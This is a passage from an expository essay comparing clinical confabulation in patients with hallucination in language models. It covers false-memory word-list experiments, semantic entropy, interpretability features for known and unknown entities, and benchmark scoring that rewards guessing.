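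A false answer also has to read smoothly. Sui and colleagues found that hallucinated replies were slightly more story-like than truthful ones. In BEGIN, the smallest of their three collections, the average scores were 0.658 for hallucinated replies and 0.561 for truthful ones, although people had written some of those replies. Their statistical model gives even a reply with the lowest possible score a 59 per cent chance of being a hallucination, compared with 73 per cent for one with the highest. They cautioned that they hadn't shown that storytelling makes replies coherent, and planned experiments with human readers. Other researchers have since used procedures from memory research, which are a more direct test of how false answers are put together than a measure of style.

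### Word lists for language models

The simplest way to try the DRM procedure on a language model is to put the lists in the prompt and ask whether a critical lure such as "sleep" was among the words. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight lists, 120 words in all. The model recognised every word on the lists, but it also accepted 11.4 per cent of the critical lures, against 5.3 per cent of other absent words. Cao and colleagues call these results "highly consistent with the DRM effect". That overstates the similarity, because Roediger and McDermott's students accepted 72 to 81 per cent of the lures. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted none.

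De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* that larger open models accept almost none of the lures. They gave each model 12 lists in one message, then asked 168 questions, and repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt. The largest models from three families accepted at most about 1 per cent of the lures. Google's Gemma 2 9B accepted 20 per cent of the lures but no other absent words, which is a real but modest DRM effect. Alibaba's Qwen2 7B accepted nearly a third of the lures and just as large a share of the other absent words, so it was prone to saying yes in general.

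These rates are low because the list remains in the model's context during the test, and attention can draw on every word of it. This is similar to letting a student keep the list on the desk during the test.

A fairer comparison would remove the exact words and leave only a summary. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. Hybrid models process text in two ways at once. Attention keeps a record that grows with every token, while a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers, is updated with each token and so has to compress what came before. Afendulev and colleagues ran a word list through several hybrid models, deleted either the attention record or the recurrent state, and then asked about the lure.

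With both the attention record and the compressed state intact, none of the models accepted any lures. With only the compressed state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 87 per cent of the lures but only 10 per cent of unrelated words. Across the four main models, the lure acceptance rate in this condition ranged from 45 to 99 per cent. Falcon-H1-7B had the highest rate, but its result is harder to interpret because it also accepted many unrelated words when it had only the attention record.

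| Who or what was tested | Critical lures accepted | Other absent words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Students (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) | 72–81% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1, lists in context (Cao and colleagues) | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, lists in context (de Langis and colleagues) | 20.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B, lists in context (de Langis and colleagues) | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, full context (Afendulev and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
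| Qwen3.5-4B, compressed state only (Afendulev and colleagues) | 87% | 10% |

Qwen3.5-4B never correctly named the word at a given position in a list when it had only the compressed state and not the attention record. The compressed state kept something like the gist and lost the details, much as fuzzy-trace theory describes.

Qwen3.5-4B also made errors of recombination. When a list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", the researchers asked whether "sunlight" had been on it. With only the compressed state, the model accepted 32 per cent of such words, compared with 18 or 5 per cent when only one of the two parts had been on the list. People make similar errors, which psychologists have called memory-conjunction errors since the early 1990s.

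Afendulev and colleagues point out that the two records normally develop together, so deleting one puts the network in a state it was not trained to handle. That disruption may cause some of the false answers. But the model accepted related words far more often than unrelated ones, which disruption alone would be unlikely to produce. The experiment suggests that human-like false memories can arise when a system keeps a compressed summary instead of the original. A model's weights also compress their training text. The experiment doesn't show whether they produce the same effect, but researchers could test this by putting word lists in the training data instead of the prompt.

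*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) considers only how close words are in meaning. It uses an embedding model, a program that converts text into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. With a similarity threshold strict enough to reject every unrelated word, 14 of 24 lures (58.3 per cent) still passed. The paper presents this as a close match to a human rate of about 55 per cent, but that is how often students recalled the lure. The threshold test is closer to recognition, for which the human rates were 72 and 81 per cent. The near-match is therefore probably a coincidence. An embedding model also does not write answers. Still, the result shows that "sleep" can look familiar purely because of what the listed words mean, without any urge to tell a story.

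### Misremembering or confabulating

Philosophers of memory disagree about whether a student who recalls "sleep" is confabulating. Causal theories, which go back to a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, hold that a person remembers an event only if something they retained from the experience links it to the present memory. Sarah Robins uses this link to distinguish misremembering from confabulation. The student is misremembering, because she retains a good deal from the list and gets one word wrong. In confabulation the link is missing altogether. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* describes the link in terms of whether the person would now remember something different if the past had been different.

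Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory holds that remembering is imagining a past event with a system that usually gets the past right, and that it requires no causal link to the original experience. On this theory, people confabulate when that system is working unreliably, even if what they say happens to be true. If the system is reliable but makes an error, they have misremembered.

We can apply each view to a chatbot's false statement that Bonhoeffer distinguished two forms of confabulation in 1904. The model has no experience of Bonhoeffer's time, so its training text has to substitute for the past experience.

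A causal theorist would ask where the "04" came from. If the network produced it because some passages place Bonhoeffer's name beside 1904, the date has a real source but is attached to the wrong event, so the answer is misremembered. If the network produced it only because many works of early psychiatry date from around then, nothing it had processed about Bonhoeffer contributed, and the answer is a confabulation. Developers could in principle find out which by retraining the model without the passages about Bonhoeffer and checking whether the answer changed. This would be enormously expensive for a large model, but nobody can remove experiences from a patient's past and rerun it.

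Michaelian's criterion depends instead on how often the process produces correct results. In the earlier invented example, the model gave "01" a probability of 0.5. If a process that is right half the time counts as unreliable, both the wrong answer "1904" and the correct answer "1901" are confabulations when that process produces them.

Deciding which process to assess is difficult, because a model may be nearly perfect on capital cities and poor on the dates of old psychiatric papers. Its reliability therefore depends on which questions we group together. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory based on reliability. Even so, Michaelian's criterion is easier to apply to language models. Anyone can estimate a model's reliability on a type of question by asking it questions with known answers, whereas tracing one date to its source requires training data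 that many developers keep private. The criterion also fits how a model works, since the model draws the true date and the false one from the same set of probabilities.

### Semantic entropy

A model's record on similar questions says little about one particular answer. The 2024 paper in Nature that defined confabulations as wrong and arbitrary answers, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, offers a test for individual questions. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. The calculation has four steps:

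1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model checks whether each answer implies the other, so "1901" and "It was in 1901" go into one group and "1904" into another.
3. Work out the share *p* of answers in each group. (A more elaborate version uses the probabilities that the network gave to the answers.)
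4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose that ten answers about Bonhoeffer split into five for 1901, three for 1904 and two for 1906. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum score, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0. A model that outputs "1904" every time gets the same score as one that outputs "1901" every time, so the score does not detect an error that the model repeats consistently.

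Grouping answers by meaning was the main advance. Entropy over exact wording counts "1901" and "It was in 1901" as different answers, so it raises many false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues compared the measures across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Between a question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for entropy over exact wording.

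A high score is a reason to doubt the model's answers to a question, but it doesn't identify which answers are false. Half of the answers about Bonhoeffer were correct. Questions with many good answers, such as "Name a neurologist", also score high. The score also depends on the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in this example would reduce the entropy to about 0.85 without adding any information to the model.

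Semantic Energy, a later method proposed in 2025, tries to extract more information from the same answers by using the raw scores that the network gives to tokens before a formula turns them into probabilities. The conversion loses some information. For example, adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Semantic Energy can therefore rate two questions differently even if the sampled answers to each question all agree.

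*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from 2026, replaces all-or-nothing groups with softer ones and uses a family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

H_α = ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

Raising α gives more weight to the largest group. With α = 2, the split of five, three and two gives 0.97 instead of 1.03. But if all ten answers share one meaning, *p* is 1 and every measure in the family gives 0. Better grouping or weighting can't reveal an error they all share. Detecting it takes other evidence, such as a document or the internal numbers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe used.

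### Changing and fixed errors in patients

Clinicians cannot measure semantic entropy in a patient in quite the same way as researchers measure it in a language model. The model starts afresh for each sample, so no answer influences the next. A healthy person asked the same question ten times would remember the first answer and probably repeat it. A patient with severe amnesia comes closer to a fresh start, because he may forget within minutes that he was asked, but his mood and surroundings will have changed by then.

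Some confabulations would clearly score close to zero. Korsakoff's patients repeated the same fictions, and the psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions would presumably have said every time that she worked at the clinic, which had once been true. A language model makes a comparable error when it keeps naming a mayor who lost office after its training ended. In both cases, strong but outdated information repeatedly produces the same wrong answer.

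The DRM lure also produces a consistent error, but across people. Students who have never met write down "sleep" because they have learned similar associations between words. Their agreement is not evidence that the word was on the list, just as ten matching answers from a chatbot are not evidence that a date is right.

The closest human counterpart to a model's arbitrary errors may be a story that a patient makes up for a single occasion. MG, who had no habit that explained why he was in a hospital waiting for a scan, told the radiologist about a friend who did not exist. He might have given a different reason on another day, but a single report is not enough to tell. Researchers could find out by asking confabulating patients the same open questions on several days and grouping the replies by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues do with a model's answers. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are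 right that most confabulations come from habits, most replies should stay the same, and those that change should appear mainly where the patient has no habit to draw on.

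## The check that should stop a false answer

A man who changed jobs last month may set off for his old office and notice the mistake at the first corner. Many memory researchers think the check that catches such mistakes fails in patients who confabulate. They use "monitoring" for any process that checks a memory or an answer before a person accepts or states it. Failed monitoring is the main alternative to the gap-filling hypothesis, but researchers disagree about what the check examines. Psychiatric Times lists three recent proposals, which place the fault in the search for memories, in judging whether a memory is of a real event, or in the sense of time.

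### Searching for a memory and editing it

Some memories come to mind as soon as a cue matches them, as when a song brings back a summer. Others have to be searched for. To remember what you did on the second Saturday in May, you have to think about where you were that month, try out possible memories and reject those that don't fit. In Morris Moscovitch's theory, confabulation occurs when this process, called strategic retrieval, fails. A cue can activate the wrong memory in anyone, but people who confabulate fail to reject it because their monitoring is poor.

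*Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009) divides the check into several processes. A rapid, preconscious "feeling of rightness" marks a memory as fitting or not. A slower, conscious "editor" examines it more thoroughly. Separate control processes determine whether the person acts on it. The paper suggests that people confabulate only when several of these processes fail together. For the psychiatrist who walked out of her therapy sessions, the idea that patients were waiting would have had to feel right, pass a check against the hospital around her, and then lead her to act.

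Moscovitch and Melo tested the theory in 1997 by giving patients cue words and asking for related personal experiences and historical events. In 2006 Asaf Gilboa and colleagues asked patients for the details of fairy tales and Bible stories. Nahum and colleagues report that confabulating patients produced more wrong details in both studies. A fairy tale such as Cinderella doesn't belong to any particular time in a patient's life, so a patient who merely mistook the past for the present should be able to tell it as well as other amnesic patients.

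These results don't fit well with C, the patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who confabulated mostly about his own life and no more than usual about general knowledge. The difference may arise because patients' errors depend on how much searching and checking a task requires. Retelling a story means finding many details, putting them in order and keeping out details from other stories, whereas naming a capital city takes a single step. Questions about one's own past usually require a lot of searching and checking too.

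*Confabulations (II)*, a review of the rival models, ends with the latest version of strategic retrieval because it can incorporate the useful parts of the others. That breadth also makes the theory hard to refute, because a fast check, a slow check and a separate control over action let it explain many patterns of symptoms after the fact. It would be easier to test if it predicted which failure leads to which form of confabulation.

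Anatomy does not settle which theory is right, because both predict confabulation after much the same injuries. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, links confabulation to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, especially the part furthest back. That area overlaps with the orbitofrontal region that Schnider emphasises.

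### Judging where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye assume that memories do not come with labels giving their origin, so people have to infer it from what a memory is like. A memory of a real conversation usually includes voices, a place and a time, while a memory of an imagined one contains more of the thinking that produced it. Reality monitoring is their term for telling real events from imagined ones. Source monitoring is broader and includes working out who said something and on which occasion.

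The woman who talked about the camel made an error of this broader sort, because she attached a real memory to the wrong occasion.

*Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* reports a brain-imaging study in which volunteers who more often mistook imagined items for ones they had seen showed less activity in a region near the bottom of the frontal lobes, close to areas where damage causes confabulation. The paper adds that confabulating patients have difficulty with reality-monitoring tasks and are sometimes biased towards judging imagined events to be real. But a correlation across volunteers cannot show what the region does, and the paper describes the region's role in confabulation as unclear.

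Johnson herself helped produce the most awkward result for the theory. In 1997 she, O'Connor and Cantor found that a confabulating patient did no worse on tests of source memory than patients who did not confabulate. One patient cannot overturn a theory, and laboratory tests may miss a fault that appears only in memories of one's own life. But people who neither confabulate nor have amnesia can do badly on these tests, so poor source memory alone does not make someone confabulate.

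In many confabulations, the person is also right about whether something happened. The young lawyer who searched for her files had presumably prepared for court many times, but she was wrong to think she was due there that day.

### Telling the present from the past

Schnider argues that the brain has a filter that signals when an idea does not belong to the present. He calls this process reality filtering.

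His test has two stages. A patient first looks at a long series of pictures, some of which reappear, and reports each repetition. Here a sense of familiarity is enough, because any familiar picture must be a repeat. An hour later, the patient sees the same pictures in a different order, with instructions to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the new one. Every picture is now familiar, but the patient should still say "no" to each one the first time it appears in this run.

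In the 1996 experiment, healthy people did about as well in the second run as in the first, and so did amnesic patients who did not act on confabulations. Every patient who did act on them had a larger increase in false "yes" answers than anyone in the other two groups. The groups were small, but this lack of overlap is more convincing than a difference between averages would be.

This result allowed two explanations. New memories might be too weak to compete with old ones, or patients might be unable to suppress old memories that no longer apply. Schnider and Radek Ptak distinguished between these explanations with four runs, separated by breaks of one, five and 30 minutes. If confabulating patients had unusually weak new memories, they should have missed more repetitions than other amnesic patients. The confabulating patients detected about as many, but their false "yes" answers rose steeply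 from run to run, which favours the second explanation.

Recordings of electrical brain activity in healthy people suggest that the filter works very early. Pictures that were familiar from the first run but had not yet appeared in the second did not evoke a frontal signal that all the others evoked 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared. Activity connected with learning and recognition differed only at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain sorts ideas by whether they concern the present before a person recognises their exact content. This could explain why patients who confabulate are so certain, because the psychiatrist's thought about her own patients would already feel current by the time she was aware of it.

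Schnider suggests that the filter developed from extinction, the ability to stop responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. His group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused reality learned the correct face as well as the others did, but had more trouble switching when the target moved. In another experiment, healthy people took a hard version of the picture test. They gave more false "yes" answers after taking L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

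Schnider's team also followed eight patients who had acted on their confabulations, and seven eventually stopped. Only patients who stopped confabulating regained normal results in the second run of the picture test. Other measures of memory and frontal function matched recovery less closely.

The theory explains less about other forms of confabulation. Nahum and colleagues used both the picture test and a learning test like the one with two faces. Patients who acted on their confabulations did badly on both. Momentary confabulation was associated with only one of the tests, and false words in a list test with neither. Actively hallucinating patients with schizophrenia also fail the picture test, so a poor result is not specific to confabulation. Much of the supporting evidence comes from Schnider's own group.

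### Where the three theories conflict

The feeling of rightness in strategic retrieval is fast and preconscious, as reality filtering is, so speed alone does not distinguish them. They also differ in what they check: Moscovitch and Gilboa's check concerns whether a memory is a suitable answer, whereas Schnider's concerns whether an idea applies now. Gilboa devised a task in which people must notice that an item only resembles one they saw before. In healthy people, this task also evoked a signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite polarity to the signal for reality filtering. Schnider takes this as evidence that the brain makes the two checks separately. That inference is reasonable, although the polarity of a scalp signal does not show what either check computes.

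Schnider also distinguishes his filter from source monitoring. Tests of source memory require conscious effort, whereas healthy people do the picture test with little effort. Source memory tests also engage a different part of the frontal lobes, on the upper outer side, and they do not predict who will act on a confabulation.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of patients, since Moscovitch and Melo selected patients by their statements and Schnider selects them by their actions. But this cannot account for the fairy-tale errors, because Gilboa and colleagues also classified patients by inappropriate acts. A patient who puts the wrong events into Cinderella is not confusing the story with anything in the present. Either those patients had two faults, or reality filtering is one part of a wider checking system. Researchers could find out which by giving both tasks to a larger group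 and looking for patients who fail only one.

### Signals of knowing inside a language model

Some of these checks could not operate in a language model. An answer that comes from the weights usually has no record of its source, so source monitoring cannot check it. A model can detect whether a fact is out of date only if the context or the training text provides a clue. Researchers have found an internal signal that is more like the feeling of rightness. It differs between names about which the model can produce facts and names about which it cannot.

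Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in two of Google's small Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

Ferrando and colleagues then examined the network's internal numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features separated the two groups across all four categories and appeared in the middle layers of the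 original network. One was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

A feature can accompany ignorance without affecting the answer, so the team strengthened features while a model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma model, it declined nearly every question. When they removed that feature's direction from the network, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. The model had declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented details about him once the team strengthened the "known" feature.

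The experiment supports a causal role for these features, but strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were weaker in the larger models. The added signal was also about twice as strong as the network's existing activity at that point, so the features may influence the model's ordinary answers less than the experiment suggests.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible explanation for the effect. Some parts of the attention mechanism normally carry facts from the position of a name to the end of the question, and they draw more heavily on known names than on unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less on even famous names, so less information about the name reached the point where the model produces its answer.

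In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in one of the company's Claude models. The model declined to answer by default, but recognising a familiar name suppressed that default. Such a circuit can misfire when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Suppose a model's training text cites Michael Kopelman's papers hundreds of times but never gives his birthday. His name could suppress the default, and the program would then draw a date even though the weights favoured none in particular.

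Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his co-authors recorded errors that fit this pattern. With web search off, they asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which he had finished in 2001. All three gave a believable title in his field, but ChatGPT dated the work to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. Nobody traced the circuits behind these answers, so a misfire of this kind is only a possible explanation.

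Recognition of a name is a crude guide to whether a model can answer a question, because it may have learned a singer's birthplace but not her date of birth. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of uncertainty about the whole question in a small Gemma chat model, just before it began its answer. They found a feature that is also active on ordinary phrases about undisclosed information, such as "platforms TBA". In pairs of one question the model went on to answer correctly and one it got wrong, the feature was stronger for the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. The model therefore contained some information about the coming error, but this did not lead it to decline.

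Asking the model directly did not recover that information well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, similarly identified internal directions connected with inventing facts about unknown names, and changed a model's behaviour by steering along them. More broadly, Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, report that uncertain inputs produce a distinctive and more complex pattern in the network's internal numbers across several model designs. But the pattern lies mostly in directions that have little effect on the output, and it splits into fragments instead of leading to a single state of abstention. They conclude that models detect their uncertainty but hallucinate because they fail to use it.

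That conclusion is too general. The 73 per cent figure shows that the signal is useful but fallible, and the probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained often ranked a wrong answer first even when the right one was on the list. Some errors occur because the signal has too little influence, and others because the signal is wrong.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that no change made while the model is answering can fix, which is nearly the reverse of the sense in the Nature paper. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model contained the relevant information but didn't use it. A better check could turn a semantic illusion into the right answer, but if the information is absent, the best a check can achieve is "I don't know".

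### Why pretraining produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model so rarely says "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. The argument begins with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that produces only valid statements could also be used to sort them, so producing them must be at least as hard as sorting them.

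To turn a language model into a sorter, Kalai and colleagues classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They test the sorter on a mixture in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. For a single question, their result is

error rate when answering ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid answers. δ measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution, from which the training examples are drawn.

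The birthday of someone who never appears in the training text is one example. Ignoring leap years, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model has no reason to prefer any date, it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the true birthdays but none of the errors, for an overall error rate of one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5 per cent when the model answers. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

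A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors. If the text it should imitate always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1 and the formula no longer implies any errors. Pretraining discourages this solution because it penalizes the model for giving a low probability to a date that appears in the text. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training tends to make δ small.

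Calibration, in its usual sense, means that claims made with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. A calibrated model can still make many false statements. If it gives the right date, "1901", a probability of 0.5, it will produce a wrong date half the time at a temperature of 1. The probabilities indicate the risk of error, but sampling from them does not prevent errors.

Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, we can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear in it only once, such as some people's birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived a lower limit on errors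 from this idea, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and abstentions.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. The full formula gives a lower minimum. With δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 8 per cent for a million examples and about 18 per cent for 100 million, so the rule of thumb needs a very large collection of facts.

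The limit does not cover every kind of error, or make errors unavoidable in a finished product. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, counted letters reliably. The word was in the prompt, so a missing fact does not explain the difference. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their limit applies to pretrained models that imitate the distribution of text, and post-training can change how often a model declines to answer.

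### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive post-training to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

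They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, which does not match its formula. An answer with a 0.5 chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should abstain.

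| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some school examinations already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the threshold and state it in their instructions. They argue that a separate test of hallucination would have little influence while the main leaderboards continue to reward guesses.

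The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Developers choose their own training rewards, which need not match the scoring of public tests. Models released into the same competition also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, as Jung and Gonen found with invented terms. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare their errors on questions that were not in their training data.

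A stated threshold also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward high-scoring outputs. Some post-training can therefore weaken the information a model needs to decide when to abstain.

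### A clinical typology applied to a small model

*The Character of Confabulation* (ICML 2026) shows that a single setting can greatly change how often a model attempts an answer. The study used 200 outputs from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a very small model by current standards, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. With reasoning switched off, the model declined 69 per cent of the questions and answered 3 per cent correctly. With reasoning switched on, it attempted every question and answered 17 per cent correctly.

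Under the usual scoring, reasoning raises the model's score from 3 points per 100 questions to 17. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer reverses the result. Without reasoning, the model gave about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions and would score −25. With reasoning, it gave 83, about three times as many, and would score −66. This calculation counts every answer that was neither correct nor a refusal as wrong.

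The study also sorted the errors using Michael Kopelman's distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. It measured how evenly the model's probability was spread over possible tokens, how elaborate the answer was, and how far the model's self-reported confidence differed from its actual confidence. When the model's reasoning was on, the study classed 29 per cent of the responses as spontaneous, because they were confident, elaborate and coherent, and 37 per cent as provoked, because they were shorter.

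Kopelman classified confabulations by what triggered them, but this study uses his terms without that criterion. A quiz question triggered every answer, so by his criterion all of them were provoked. A model that reasons at length may also produce more elaborate text whether or not its answer is right.

The automatic labels agreed reasonably well with 50 labels assigned by hand (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This is evidence that the categories are consistent, but it does not show that they correspond to different faults. If the 200 outputs were split evenly between the two settings, the 66 per cent figure for all confabulations has a margin of error of about nine points. The change from 69 per cent refusals to none is far too large to be chance, but it may be specific to this small model.

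### Damaged, untrained or overruled

The psychiatrist had presumably told the present from the past without difficulty for decades before her aneurysm burst. The rupture damaged that check, and patients like her often recover it. Few language models have had a working check and then lost it. GPT-4 lost some calibration during post-training, which is a kind of damage, but good calibration in the pretrained model would not have stopped it from guessing. A pretrained model has no reliable habit of declining questions for later damage to destroy.

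"Untrained" describes most of the problem better, if it refers to the use of the signal and not to the signal itself. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on pretrained Gemma models, which had not yet been taught to decline. The same features affected refusals in the chat version. Google had included examples that encourage refusals in Gemma's post-training, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training repurposed an existing mechanism. How well the mechanism works would then depend on which examples the developers chose and how they scored the answers.

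Sometimes a check that can work is overridden. The small DeepSeek model had the same weights in both settings, yet it declined most questions in one and none in the other. In the Claude circuit, a familiar name suppresses a refusal that would otherwise have occurred. Neither case requires damage, and in both the model can decline under slightly different conditions.

Developers can test whether further training has improved the check or only made a model more reluctant to answer. If training ties abstention more closely to a real signal of ignorance, the model should decline more of the questions it would have got wrong and few of those it would have got right. If training only makes the model more reluctant, it will decline more of both. Jung and Gonen found that models which often declined invented terms also tended to decline real ones, which suggests that some of the difference in how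 often current models decline comes from general reluctance.

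## Invented reasons for one's own answers

When the small Gemma model leaned towards claiming to know unknown names, its report about itself did not reflect information in its network. People make comparable mistakes about why they did something, often when their memory is sound. Only the broader definitions of confabulation, such as Hirstein's, include these mistakes.

Invented reasons are in one respect easier to study than false memories, because an experimenter can secretly arrange the cause of a choice and then compare it with the reason the person gives. Researchers can do the same with a language model by planting a hint in a question or changing the numbers inside the network.

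### Split brains and identical stockings

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. Surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to relieve severe epilepsy. After this operation, a picture shown briefly to one side of where the patient is looking reaches only the hemisphere on the opposite side. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people.

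P.S. saw a snow scene on the left and a chicken claw on the right, and then had to point to related pictures. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. When the researchers asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for actions whose causes it cannot access.

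P.S. could see his hand pointing to the shovel, so his answer was a reasonable guess, but he stated it as a fact. Gazzaniga reported such episodes in only a few patients, so they don't show how often split-brain patients invent reasons instead of saying "I don't know". Surgery had also cut the route that normally carries information between these patients' hemispheres.

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper described a consumer survey of people with intact brains, in which shoppers chose the best of four articles of clothing laid out in a row. In one version 378 people compared different nightgowns, and in the other 52 people compared identical pairs of stockings. The four pairs of stockings, from left to right, received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

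Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and instead explain them with a plausible theory of why someone would choose a thing. In other experiments, outsiders who had only read or heard about the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. If participants had observed the real causes in their own minds, their accounts should have been better than the outsiders' guesses. Bortolotti points out that such a theory fails when the true cause is stranger than the invented one. Someone using it might cite the softness of a pair of stockings, which is a good reason to choose them, and overlook their place on a table, which seems an absurd one.

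Bortolotti describes three shoppers who all say they chose the brightest pair of stockings. Sylvia's pair really did look brightest to her, perhaps because of its position, so she is wrong about the stockings but gives her real reason. Roberto chose his pair because of its position and made up the reason about brightness afterwards. Swati took "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice, so she never tried to report its cause. Only Roberto confabulates in the way Nisbett and Wilson suppose. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of the study, but the shoppers' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish the three cases.

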